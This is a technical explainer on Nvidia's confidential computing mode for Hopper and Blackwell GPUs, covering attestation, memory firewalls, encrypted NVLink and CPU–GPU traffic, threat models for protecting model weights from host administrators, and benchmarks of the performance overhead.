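# Confidential Computing on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

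## How the confidential computing mode protects a GPU

Confidential computing means processing data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor where the hardware prevents the machine's operator from reading or altering the contents. Intel and AMD first built TEEs into server CPUs. Nvidia extended the idea to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large AI models, with its Hopper generation, first in the H100 and later in the H200. Nvidia opened early access to the feature in July 2023 and general access in February 2024. The next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, also supports it, as does Rubin, which Nvidia counts as the third generation.

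### Why weights need protection in use

Model weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Encryption protects them well on a disk or a network connection, but a GPU multiplies unencrypted numbers, so the weights must stay unencrypted in its memory while the model runs.

On an ordinary server, administrators can read and change the GPU's memory and control registers across PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects CPU and GPU (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). Nvidia publishes the design of its confidential computing mode only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest by instrumenting Nvidia's open-source drivers and comparing what they saw with the company's patents.

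How much the exposure matters depends on who owns the model, who owns the data that goes into it, and who runs the machines, three roles that Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes. A company that runs its own model on its own servers mainly has to worry about its own staff, while one that rents servers also has to worry about the cloud provider's staff. Nvidia now promotes confidential computing for a harder case, in which a model company installs proprietary weights in a customer's data centre and wants to keep them from the customer's administrators.

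The adversary is therefore someone who legitimately controls the server, or an intruder who has taken control of it. As host administrator, this person controls the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines and ordinarily has access to all their memory. Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that gives technicians remote access to nearly everything in the machine. Someone standing next to the server can put a probe on the bus and record its traffic. PCIe analysers are common laboratory equipment, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Gu and colleagues add that the adversary may write new firmware to the GPU, move it from one virtual machine to another, or pull it out of its slot.

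Protection starts on the CPU with a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The CPU encrypts the CVM's memory and hides it from the host, using Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Each CVM has its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller uses to encrypt whatever the CVM writes to memory. The customer's programs and Nvidia's driver both run inside the CVM.

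The same barrier shuts out devices, including the GPU. Confidential computing mode (CC mode) is the GPU setting that extends a CVM's protection to the GPU, and it cannot work without the CPU's protection. Data normally passes between the CVM and the GPU through bounce buffers, which are areas of ordinary shared memory that hold only encrypted data.

### Starting a Hopper GPU in CC mode

The host, which is the adversary here, switches CC mode on. This is acceptable because the server holds no secrets yet and the customer will check the setting before sending anything. A small memory chip attached to the GPU stores the setting, which takes effect at the next reset. According to Nvidia, during boot the GPU's firmware (the low-level software that runs its internal controllers) wipes the GPU's state and memory, sets up a hardware firewall, and only then enables the PCIe connection.

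Under secure boot, every piece of firmware must pass a signature check before it runs. Gu and colleagues traced the chain of checks on Hopper from a separate root-of-trust chip, where the board has one, through three controllers on the GPU: the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor, and SEC2, which Nvidia designed for security work. The driver places signed firmware images for the GPU System Processor in unprotected memory and sends their address to the Foundation Security Processor, which copies them and verifies the signature. A host administrator could tamper with the images in unprotected memory, but the altered code would fail the check. Because part of the GPU's firmware ships with the driver, a driver update can replace that part without rewriting the chips on the board.

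Next, the driver and the GPU agree on encryption keys. They open a session under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices, and perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties establish a shared secret even if others can read their messages. From this secret they derive 44 keys on an H100. The eight copy engines, which move data in bulk, use 32 of them. Each engine has four, because the two transfer directions use different keys, as do ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel. The GPU System Processor and SEC2 have six keys each.

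AES-GCM with 256-bit keys encrypts the bulk data and computes a tag over each message, so the receiver can detect any change made in transit. Each message uses a new number, the initialisation vector, which both ends count up independently, so a message that an attacker records and resends fails the check. The scheme is safe only if no key is used with the same vector twice, so the software must replace keys before the vectors run out. Support for key rotation was incomplete in the August 2025 software release. Nvidia (2025) listed none for Blackwell's single-GPU mode or for Protected PCIe, Hopper's eight-GPU mode, and told Protected PCIe users to shut down and relaunch the CVM to get new keys.

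Attestation lets a remote party check which device, firmware and settings are running before it sends secrets, because a shared secret alone does not identify the device at the other end of a connection. The GPU produces a signed hardware report for this check. Nvidia burns a unique private identity key into each GPU's fuses at manufacture. The GPU derives another key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs the report with that key. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a component or its configuration, and the report has room for 64 of them.

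A program called the verifier then does the checking, either inside the CVM or on a remote service that Nvidia runs. It follows a chain of five certificates from the individual GPU up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It checks with Nvidia's revocation service whether any certificate has been revoked. It also compares each measurement with the values that Nvidia publishes for that version of the driver and firmware, and any mismatch causes verification to fail. Sites with no outside connection can do all this locally, but they risk relying on an out-of-date revocation list.

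A successful check shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running code that Nvidia released, in the expected configuration. It does not show whether that code has flaws, and an attacker who could forge the report would defeat the check. It is not entirely clear which part of the GPU signs the report. Nvidia's engineers have named the Foundation Security Processor in a talk and SEC2 in patents. Gu and colleagues think the difference does not affect security, because both controllers are inside the trusted boundary.

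After attestation, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" bit. Because users can set it by hand, the bit protects more against forgetting to attest than against carelessness. If the bit is later cleared, the driver fails to load, and according to Nvidia the only way to recover is to reset the whole virtual machine.

The check that matters most to an owner of weights comes before the decryption key is released. The weights reach the server encrypted, and the key stays with a key broker, a service that releases secrets only after examining the evidence. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, that evidence combines the GPU's report with measurements of the CPU's TEE. If both pass, the broker sends the key to the CVM. Software there decrypts the weights in protected memory, re-encrypts them under a session key,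 and sends them to the GPU, where a copy engine decrypts them before computation starts. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. When the customer leaves, the host resets the GPU, and the firmware wipes its state and memory again.

### The protected region and its firewalls

Once the weights are on the GPU, Nvidia protects them by blocking outside access to most of the GPU's memory. This compute protected region holds code and data in plaintext, and the processor can work on them at full speed. The small remainder is accessible from outside and serves as a staging area for encrypted data.

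One firewall, facing the PCIe bus, blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers, which configure the device. To test the register protection on an H100, Gu and colleagues acted as an attacker and read the whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with CC mode off and then on. With the mode off, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25 per cent an error code. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero and only 1,042, about 0.02 per cent, returned a non-zero value. Nvidia leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the device, but it does not document what these ones do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why each has to stay visible. The scan tested only reads, so it does not show what an attacker might achieve by writing to the registers.

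Another firewall blocks neighbouring GPUs from reading the protected region directly over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. In the full scheme, the sending GPU encrypts its data and writes the ciphertext to the unprotected part of its memory. The receiving GPU then copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own protected region. Protected PCIe omits this encryption.

The GPU's compute engines do the arithmetic. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region of memory, any attempt it makes to reach memory outside that region causes a fault. A program that has read the weights therefore cannot write them directly to memory the host can read. Data leaves through the copy engines, which encrypt whatever goes from protected to unprotected memory and decrypt and check whatever comes in.

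CC mode also disables the debugging port and limits the management controller to basic information about the card's health. It turns off the performance counters because an observer could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Developers who need the counters can choose a separate mode, CC-DevTools, which enables them and keeps the encrypted paths. A GPU in that mode fails attestation by design, so an operator cannot secretly substitute it for one in CC mode.

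Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's drivers and firmware protect most bulk data and commands, but that some queue headers and completion signals still cross shared memory in plaintext. Nertney and Mandakolathur's statement that all traffic entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted is therefore a little too strong.

### Nvidia's threat model

According to Nvidia's white paper, which the company revised in August 2025 to cover Blackwell, CC mode should withstand software attacks, basic physical attacks, software rollback, cryptographic attacks, and the rollback or replay of data. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are out of scope.

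A hostile administrator could attempt software attacks such as reading the CVM's memory or reaching the GPU through the management controller. In a rollback attack, the adversary installs an older software version to exploit a flaw that a later version fixed. Secure boot alone may accept the old version because its signature is valid, but the attestation report identifies the driver and firmware versions, so a verifier can reject outdated ones. Replay attacks fail because AES-GCM uses counters as initialization vectors.

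The white paper uses "basic physical attacks" to mean attacks with interposers, which are probes that sit on a connection and record the data crossing it. Its examples are interposers on the PCIe bus and on the server's main memory. The GPU's session keys protect the bus, and the CPU's memory encryption protects main memory.

The white paper does not define the boundary between basic and sophisticated attacks. Gu and colleagues give opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as an example of a sophisticated attack. HBM is the GPU's main memory and sits in the same package as the processor. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia's documents have differed on which physical attacks are in scope. Its post on the early-access release listed physical attacks as in scope without qualification. Its current guide to Confidential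 Containers, a way of running CVMs under the cluster software Kubernetes, puts most physical attacks out of scope and advises operators to keep servers in physically secure data centres.

That advice suits a customer who rents from a large cloud company with guarded buildings. It is less suitable when a model's weights are in a customer's own data centre, because the people who control physical access are the ones the model owner wants to keep out. There, the protection depends on the assumption that the customer lacks the means to open a GPU package.

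The exclusion of denial of service matters much less to a model owner. An operator can always cut the power, but this reveals nothing because the keys that protect the CVM and the GPU are temporary and disappear when the machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

The design has two other limits. CC mode doesn't protect against flaws in the software inside the CVM, so a serving program with a bug that lets remote users read files will leak them in CC mode too. And the CVM handles the weights before the GPU does and has full rights to configure the GPU, so a successful attack on the CPU's protection also defeats the GPU's. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen works, published between 2022 and 2026, on flaws in AMD's and Intel's designs.

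### Products and modes

Single-GPU passthrough, in which the host hands one whole GPU to one CVM, was the first mode to reach customers. Nvidia announced its general availability on Hopper with version 12.4 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The largest models don't fit in one GPU's memory. Nvidia's benchmark uses Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters at eight bits each. Its weights alone take up about 400 gigabytes, five times the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

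For models of that size on Hopper, Nvidia released Protected PCIe with CUDA 12.8. Its attestation covers the eight GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. The mode works only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers and requires assigning all eight GPUs to the same CVM. A Hopper customer can therefore give a CVM only one confidential GPU or eight.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, but the software for it arrived after the hardware. The August 2025 release still allowed only one B200 per CVM. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performance NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported working eight-GPU B200 systems with the 590 driver. The table below draws on the August 2025 release notes, Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, and Nvidia's *Release Notes* for Confidential Containers, which added the B300.

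| GPU | Mode | GPUs in one CVM | What the mode encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Single-GPU passthrough | 1 | CPU–GPU traffic |
| H100, H200 | Protected PCIe | 8, with 4 NVSwitch chips | CPU–GPU traffic; NVLink stays in plaintext |
| B200, B300 | Single-GPU passthrough | 1 | CPU–GPU traffic |
| B200, B300 | Multi-GPU passthrough | Up to 8 | CPU–GPU traffic and NVLink |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Single-GPU passthrough | 1 | CPU–GPU traffic and external GPU memory |

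Unlike the other GPUs, the RTX PRO 6000 has its memory chips outside the processor package, where a probe could reach the wiring, so it encrypts the data it stores in them. Confidential Containers require every GPU in a server to be in CC mode, so operators cannot reserve only part of a server for confidential work.

### Four kinds of fix

The limitations of the Hopper design have had different remedies, and the useful way to sort them is by what somebody has to replace.

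Some protections need new GPU silicon. NVLink encryption at close to full speed, for example, relies on cryptographic circuits that Nvidia built into Blackwell's links. No update can add these circuits to an H100, so its owner would need a new GPU to get this feature.

Some features need a new CPU or other platform hardware, so they depend on Intel, AMD and the server makers as well as Nvidia. The main example is TEE-I/O, which lets a device join a CPU's trusted execution environment and read its memory directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify that the GPU and the CPU must both support the standards behind TEE-I/O, that any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through, and that the firmware and driver must also support it. A Blackwell GPU therefore can't use TEE-I/O in a server with an older CPU that lacks this support.

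Many weaknesses can be fixed by updating the firmware or driver on machines already in service, as with multi-GPU support on the B200. The server's operator has to install the board's firmware and may be slow to do it. The model owner can't install it but can put some pressure on the operator, because the key broker can withhold the decryption key from any server whose attestation report shows an old version.

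The last kind is a change to application software, which the model's operator can make alone. In the August 2025 release, CUDA's usual function for timing GPU work was unavailable in CC mode. FlashInfer, a library for running language models, times several versions of a routine to pick the fastest, and it could not compare them properly without reliable timings. Its developers switched to reading a clock register on the GPU, and users only had to update the library.

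## Traffic between GPUs: plaintext on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell

A model too large for one GPU is split across several, which exchange intermediate results. On an eight-GPU Hopper server, those results cross the circuit board in plaintext. Blackwell encrypts them in the link itself. The best measurements show an overhead of a few per cent for serving a model and more for training one. However, the measurements disagree, and some of the overhead attributed to encryption also appears on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt this traffic.

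### What crosses the links

Tensor parallelism is one way to split a model across GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes a partial result, and the GPUs must add their partial results together, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before the next stage can start. According to Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, written for Tinfoil, a company that serves models inside TEEs, every layer needs one all-reduce after its attention block and another after its feed-forward block. A model with 60 layers therefore needs about 120 all-reduces for each token it generates. They carry activations, the intermediate numbers that a layer computes from its input and its weights.

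Other ways of splitting a model send less data between GPUs. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds consecutive layers and sends its activations to the next GPU once. Mixture-of-experts models route each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. These experts can be spread across GPUs, so that a token's activations travel to the GPUs holding its chosen experts.

During training, GPUs also exchange gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. In distributed data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on its own batch of examples, and the GPUs combine their gradients before the weights change. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, a ring all-reduce. With three GPUs, each one splits its gradients into three chunks and passes one chunk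 to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After two steps each GPU holds the total for one chunk, and two more steps pass the finished chunks around the ring. With n GPUs the exchange takes 2(n−1) steps.

What an eavesdropper can learn depends on how the work is split across the GPUs. Activations encode users' prompts, and a long record of them narrows down the model's weights without revealing them outright. Gradients can reveal more. If a company fine-tunes a model whose starting weights are public, someone who records the gradients and knows the training settings could in principle replay the updates and recover the private fine-tuned weights. The most direct leak comes from fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the weights and collects the rest over the link before computing.

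### From encrypted design to Protected PCIe

Nvidia originally designed Hopper to encrypt traffic between GPUs. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a conference talk by engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft, described the copy-engine scheme outlined earlier, in which the engines share a session key and the ciphertext waits in a bounce buffer in the receiver's unprotected memory. Programs can normally read a neighbouring GPU's memory directly through a pointer, which is faster, but in CC mode the software and the hardware firewall both block this.

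This detour slows traffic between GPUs. Nvidia wrote in its first white paper on the subject, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (July 2023), that the encrypted buffers reduce throughput, but gave no figure. The same paper listed NVLink beside PCIe as a physical connection that an attacker could tap to read a customer's data. In the August 2025 revision, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention only PCIe in that passage.

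Few customers probably ever used Hopper's encrypted links. Nvidia's post on early access showed a server with two of its four H100s in one CVM, but general access, which opened the following year, covered only one GPU per CVM. Lee and colleagues found that Nvidia had documented its protocols for several GPUs but had not publicly released a driver that could run several GPUs in one CVM. Neither they nor Nvidia published a measurement of the encrypted links on real hardware.

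Protected PCIe then dropped the encryption between GPUs, which Nvidia's release post lists as a change made to improve performance. The mode instead isolates the GPUs and their switches as one group. This is probably why a customer has to take the whole group, since if two customers shared the switches, plaintext from one would pass through chips that also served the other. A hostile administrator still cannot read the traffic through software, because the host has no access to the switches or to the protected memory at either end. The wiring between the chip packages remains exposed. Without AES-GCM's tags, the receiving GPU also has no cryptographic check that nobody altered the data on the way.

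A Hopper customer whose model fits on one GPU therefore loses nothing, since no traffic goes to another GPU. Customers who need more than one GPU also face some smaller restrictions. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, Protected PCIe supports only NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, and does not support CUDA's mechanism for sharing GPU memory between processes.

### The reported 41-fold slowdown

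The most alarming figures for encrypted GPU links come from Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California. Training GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model, on four GPUs took 41.6 times as long per iteration with protection as without. The average over six models was 8.68 times as long, and on eight GPUs GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long.

None of this time was spent in Nvidia's encryption, because the researchers had no driver for several confidential GPUs. They wrote their own AES-GCM code as ordinary CUDA programs and ran it on the GPUs around each transfer. In Nvidia's design, copy engines with built-in encryption do that work. Ordinary programs are a poor substitute, partly because each step in computing an AES-GCM tag depends on the one before, while a GPU is fast only when it can do many things at once. The researchers reduced this problem by splitting each message into up to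 65,536 separately tagged chains.

They checked the emulation against a real H100 in CC mode. Emulated training times were within 16 and 13 per cent of the real ones for two image models, and differed by 1.3 per cent on average for the language models. The test confirmed that the emulation is about right for traffic between CPU and GPU. Because it used only one GPU, it did not test traffic between GPUs, which produces nearly all of the slowdown.

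The slowdown depends heavily on how often the GPUs communicate. In each of the 2(n−1) steps of a ring all-reduce, a GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another, so k all-reduces need 4k(n−1) cryptographic operations per GPU. PyTorch, which the researchers used for training, sends gradients in buckets as soon as they are ready. For GPT-2-XL that meant 142 all-reduces per iteration, or 1,704 operations per GPU on four GPUs, compared with 60 for the image model ResNet-50. GPT-2-XL also ran with a single example per GPU, so each iteration had little computation relative to the encryption work. Raising the bucket setting to 400 megabytes cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times on four GPUs and 1.62 times on two.

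The 41.6 figure does not apply to any product Nvidia sells, because Protected PCIe leaves the links unencrypted and Blackwell encrypts them with dedicated circuits. The study is more useful as a guess at how much adding encryption in software would slow training on Hopper. The slowdown might be threefold after tuning, for a model that is small by current standards.

### How hard the links are to tap

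A short thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, gives the case for leaving Hopper's links in plaintext. A user asked whether a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. The responder confirmed that it could, then explained why the attack would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment to capture and decode its traffic is presumably harder to obtain than PCIe analysers. The attacker would probably have to alter the circuit board to insert it. Inserting it might also disturb the signal enough to slow the machine or corrupt data, which the user might notice. The responder called Protected PCIe mode an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand.

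These arguments about cost and skill work well against a technician with an hour alone in the server room. They are much weaker against a state intelligence service or a rich competitor that has the server in its own building and needs only one working analyser. Unlike a secret key, the proprietary protocol is the same on every H100, so a team could buy a server, spend months learning to decode its links, and then apply what it learned to the machine that holds the weights.

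Someone who owns the server can alter the board without much difficulty before it goes into service. Attestation would probably not reveal the change, because the measurements that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list for the GPU's report cover fuses, firmware, microcode, and the start-up and runtime states of hardware and software, but not the board's wiring.

Detection is the weakest of the three arguments when the model's owner is far away. Slow links and occasional errors look like failing hardware, and the operator would normally be the one to investigate them. By the time anyone investigates, the attacker has already recorded some traffic.

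A better argument, missing from the reply, is that the GPUs exchange data so fast, over so many parallel lanes, that a useful recording needs a lot of fast equipment. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out for a well-funded attacker. Nobody in the thread cites an actual attempt, so both sides are estimating the difficulty.

Protected PCIe therefore protects weights on a customer's premises well against the customer's administrators, but it may not protect them against the customer's engineers. Nvidia could in principle restore Hopper's copy-engine method with new software, but that would bring back the loss of throughput that led Nvidia to drop it.

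### Encryption inside Blackwell's links

Blackwell's NVLink hardware encrypts traffic between GPUs. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the user who had eight-GPU B200 systems working with the 590 driver said that NVLink encryption was fully on. Encrypting these links requires a new GPU and a driver that supports it, but not a new CPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran encrypted links on a server whose CPU and GPUs still communicated through bounce buffers.

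Encryption also means the customer no longer has to trust the NVSwitch chips. On Hopper they handle plaintext, but on Blackwell they forward ciphertext, so a compromised switch exposes little beyond how much data is moving. The drawback is that the switches cannot add encrypted numbers. NVSwitch can normally do the arithmetic of an all-reduce itself. Each GPU sends its data once, and the switch adds everything together and returns the result. With CC mode on, Blackwell disables the multicast feature that this depends on, so the GPUs pass partial sums among themselves, which takes more bandwidth and occupies their compute engines.

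Verma and Drean give this as one reason Blackwell lost more performance than Hopper in their tests, assuming that Hopper's trusted switches can still do the arithmetic. However, Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list the multicast calls as unsupported in Protected PCIe too. Verma and Drean used a later driver, which may support them. If it doesn't, the loss of multicast cannot explain the difference between the two generations.

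### What encryption takes from the link

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low losses, but their method is careful. They used one server with eight B200s, kept the disks and model files identical, and changed only the GPU's CC setting and the CPU's protection of the virtual machine. They also rebooted between runs, after finding that an earlier test had left a GPU in a bad state and made a 2 per cent loss look like 16 per cent. They measured the link itself on four of the GPUs. The losses below are recalculated from their raw figures.

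| Test on four B200s | CC mode off | CC mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way write by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
| One-way read by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| One-way read by compute engines | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18.1% |
| One-way write by compute engines | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18.3% |
| All-reduce with NCCL | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
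| All-to-all exchange with NCCL | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
| Median delay of a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 10 per cent for both NCCL tests, but the losses calculated from their own throughput figures are larger. All-reduce fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of 16 per cent, and all-to-all lost 13 per cent. The difference matters because tensor parallelism uses all-reduce repeatedly.

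A simple formula converts lost bandwidth into lost time. Suppose that traffic between GPUs takes up a share s of each step and that nothing else can run meanwhile. If bandwidth falls by a fraction b, the traffic takes 1/(1−b) times as long, and the whole step lengthens by

s × b/(1−b).

With s at 30 per cent and b at 16 per cent, the step lengthens by 0.30 × 0.16/0.84, or 5.7 per cent. The actual increase is smaller if the GPUs can compute while they communicate. Even a step that consisted only of communication could lengthen by no more than 0.16/0.84, about 19 per cent.

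The formula leaves out delay, which Verma and Drean measured on eight B300s and eight H200s. CC mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between GPUs on the B300s, which agrees with the extra 11 microseconds in the table. It added 9 to 13 microseconds on the H200s, although Hopper's links carry plaintext, so encryption on the wire cannot be the main source of the delay. Verma and Drean attribute it to set-up work that the GPU's firmware does for each operation between GPUs in CC mode, and say that the exact cause lies in code Nvidia has not published. Large transfers kept 89 per cent of their bandwidth on the B300s and 94 per cent on the H200s, so encryption does not explain all of the bandwidth loss either.

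### Serving a model on eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid's main serving test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active for each token. They ran it with tensor parallelism across all eight B200s on SGLang, a widely used serving program, with patches for CC mode. Prompts were 1,024 tokens long and answers 2,048, and the server handled 32 requests at a time. CC mode reduced median throughput by 3.6 per cent in one session and 2.8 per cent in another, with five runs per setting in each. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight cut the throughput loss to 1.5 per cent and still delivered 94 per cent of the eight-GPU throughput.

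The loss was larger for shorter answers, at 7.0 per cent with 1,024 tokens, 10.1 per cent with 512 and 14.4 per cent with 256. Asad and Grunseid explain that a server first reads the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, in which the all-reduces are large and all other work waits for the link. It then writes the answer one token at a time, with all-reduces small enough for other work to mask their delay. A longer answer has more of these steps, so prefill takes up a smaller share of the total time. Each figure comes from a single run, and Asad and Grunseid say runs vary by about two percentage points. The variation shows in the results for 2,048-token answers, where the loss was 1.1 per cent in this series and 4.8 per cent in another.

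Lost bandwidth probably does not account for all of the 14.4 per cent loss of throughput. That loss means the work took about 17 per cent longer, and by the formula, lost bandwidth alone would explain this only if the GPUs spent 88 per cent of their time waiting for one another.

The delay on each exchange should slow the server most when it handles a single request, because there is little computing to hide it. If each of 120 all-reduces took an extra 12 microseconds, every token would take 1.4 milliseconds longer. In Asad and Grunseid's single-request test a token took about 5.8 milliseconds, so a delay of that size would have been obvious. They found CC mode 2.4 per cent faster, which is noise. Verma and Drean saw a large loss with vLLM, another serving program, which they had not adapted to CC mode. Running one request at a time, Kimi K2.6 kept 46 per cent of its normal throughput when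 split across eight B300s and 59 per cent when split across four. At 128 simultaneous requests the figures were 68 and 73 per cent. Much of that loss comes from the delay on commands from the CPU, which software can mostly remove, but the gap between four and eight GPUs suggests that the exchanges add to it. Most likely, the delay affects exchanges that a program launches one by one, and SGLang's own all-reduce routine avoided it.

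Both teams advise splitting a model no more widely than it needs. The way it is split also appears to matter. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 with its attention layers split across pairs of GPUs, and the loss grew from 9.0 to 14.5 per cent as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With the larger Qwen3.5, run without tensor parallelism, the loss shrank from 11.1 to 1.9 per cent over the same range. They present this as a comparison of the two ways of splitting, but the models and the number of GPUs (four against eight) also differed.

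Nvidia's own test, on the same Qwen model and a B300 server, is consistent with these results. Nvidia reported throughput losses between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent, the largest with short prompts and 128 simultaneous requests. A well-configured server that writes answers of ordinary length can reasonably be expected to lose a low to middle single-digit percentage of its throughput.

### Training

Protecting training adds more overhead, and the two independent teams' results are further apart. Asad and Grunseid timed training steps with and without CC mode, while Verma and Drean reported throughput, which the table converts into extra time per step. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by updating a small set of added weights, and FP8 is an 8-bit number format that should make the arithmetic faster.

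| Source | GPUs | Training run | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, FP8 | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% |
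| Verma and Drean | 8 H200, plaintext links | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200, plaintext links | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% |

In the H200 rows, Hopper lost about as much performance as Blackwell, even though it encrypts nothing between its GPUs. The two machines ran different models, and each figure comes from one run per setting, so the results aren't enough to compare the two generations. But they make it unlikely that NVLink encryption causes most of the overhead in these runs. Verma and Drean say that CC mode adds a fixed amount of time to each training step, for launching work and moving data, and that this slows LoRA proportionally more because a LoRA step involves less computing.

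Asad and Grunseid, by contrast, attribute their whole training overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Their measurements are hard to reconcile with that. A bandwidth loss of 16 per cent would lengthen a step by at most 19 per cent, even if the step were all communication, so it could not lengthen any step by 24 per cent. To lengthen by 13 per cent, a step would have to be about 70 per cent communication. Even the worst bandwidth loss they measured, 18.3 per cent, would lengthen a step by at most 22 per cent. They explain the FP8 result by saying that FP8 shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But without CC mode their FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 13.95 seconds of their 16-bit step. Something else must be adding to the overhead, perhaps the same delay on each exchange.

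The bandwidth loss on Blackwell comes from the chip's circuits and is permanent. If Verma and Drean are right that Nvidia's firmware causes the delay on each exchange, an update could shorten it on both Blackwell and Hopper, but only Nvidia can write that update.

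## Traffic between CPU and GPU: bounce buffers and Blackwell's TEE-I/O

Before a model can run, its weights must be copied from the CVM to the GPU. CC mode makes this copy about five times slower on a B200, because a single CPU core encrypts all the data. Hopper has the same bottleneck. Blackwell has hardware for a direct route, TEE-I/O, but in mid-2026 the surrounding software did not yet support it. A model that stays in GPU memory takes some seconds longer to start but runs almost as fast afterwards. Workloads that keep moving data between CPU and GPU slow down much more.

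### One block of weights through a bounce buffer

When a serving program inside the CVM loads a model's decrypted weights onto the GPU, Nvidia's driver moves them in small pieces from private memory, which the host cannot read. Asad and Grunseid probed the decryption routine on their B200 server while data came back from the GPU. They counted 17,505 calls for 8.44 gibibytes, or about 517 kilobytes per call, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. If the pieces sent to the GPU are the same size, 140 gigabytes of weights make about 270,000 of them.

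*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) describes how a block of data moves from the CPU to an H100 attached to an Intel TDX server. The block starts in private memory. A CPU core encrypts it with AES-GCM and writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer in shared memory. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, decrypts it and writes the plaintext into HBM. The GPU computes a tag for the block and compares it with the tag that came with the ciphertext. If they differ, decryption fails and the program gets an error.

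To create the bounce buffer, the Linux kernel changes the attributes of some private pages so that the CPU's memory encryption no longer covers them, and the hypervisor takes over their page tables. A hostile administrator can therefore access the buffer but finds only ciphertext, so Hopper's main weakness on this path is speed.

The two ends of the path are badly matched because the GPU decrypts with dedicated engines, while the CPU encrypts in software, running OpenSSL on a general-purpose core with the processor's AES instructions.

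Weights that arrive from a virtual disk or network card have already passed through a different bounce buffer, the Linux kernel's general-purpose SWIOTLB. Asad and Grunseid traced SWIOTLB and saw it carry disk and network traffic but never GPU traffic, for which Nvidia's driver keeps its own buffers. Verma and Drean give SWIOTLB as an example of the GPU's staging area, but the trace is better evidence. Even with a faster route to the GPU, weights loaded from disk would still pass through SWIOTLB.

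### Why Hopper cannot skip the detour

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that under TDX and SEV-SNP, a device can access only the pages that a CVM has marked as shared. The rule exists because an ordinary PCIe read request carries no proof of who sent it. The host assigns device addresses, and an interposer can forge traffic. Even if the CPU accepted a request from the right GPU, it would send the data across the bus in plaintext.

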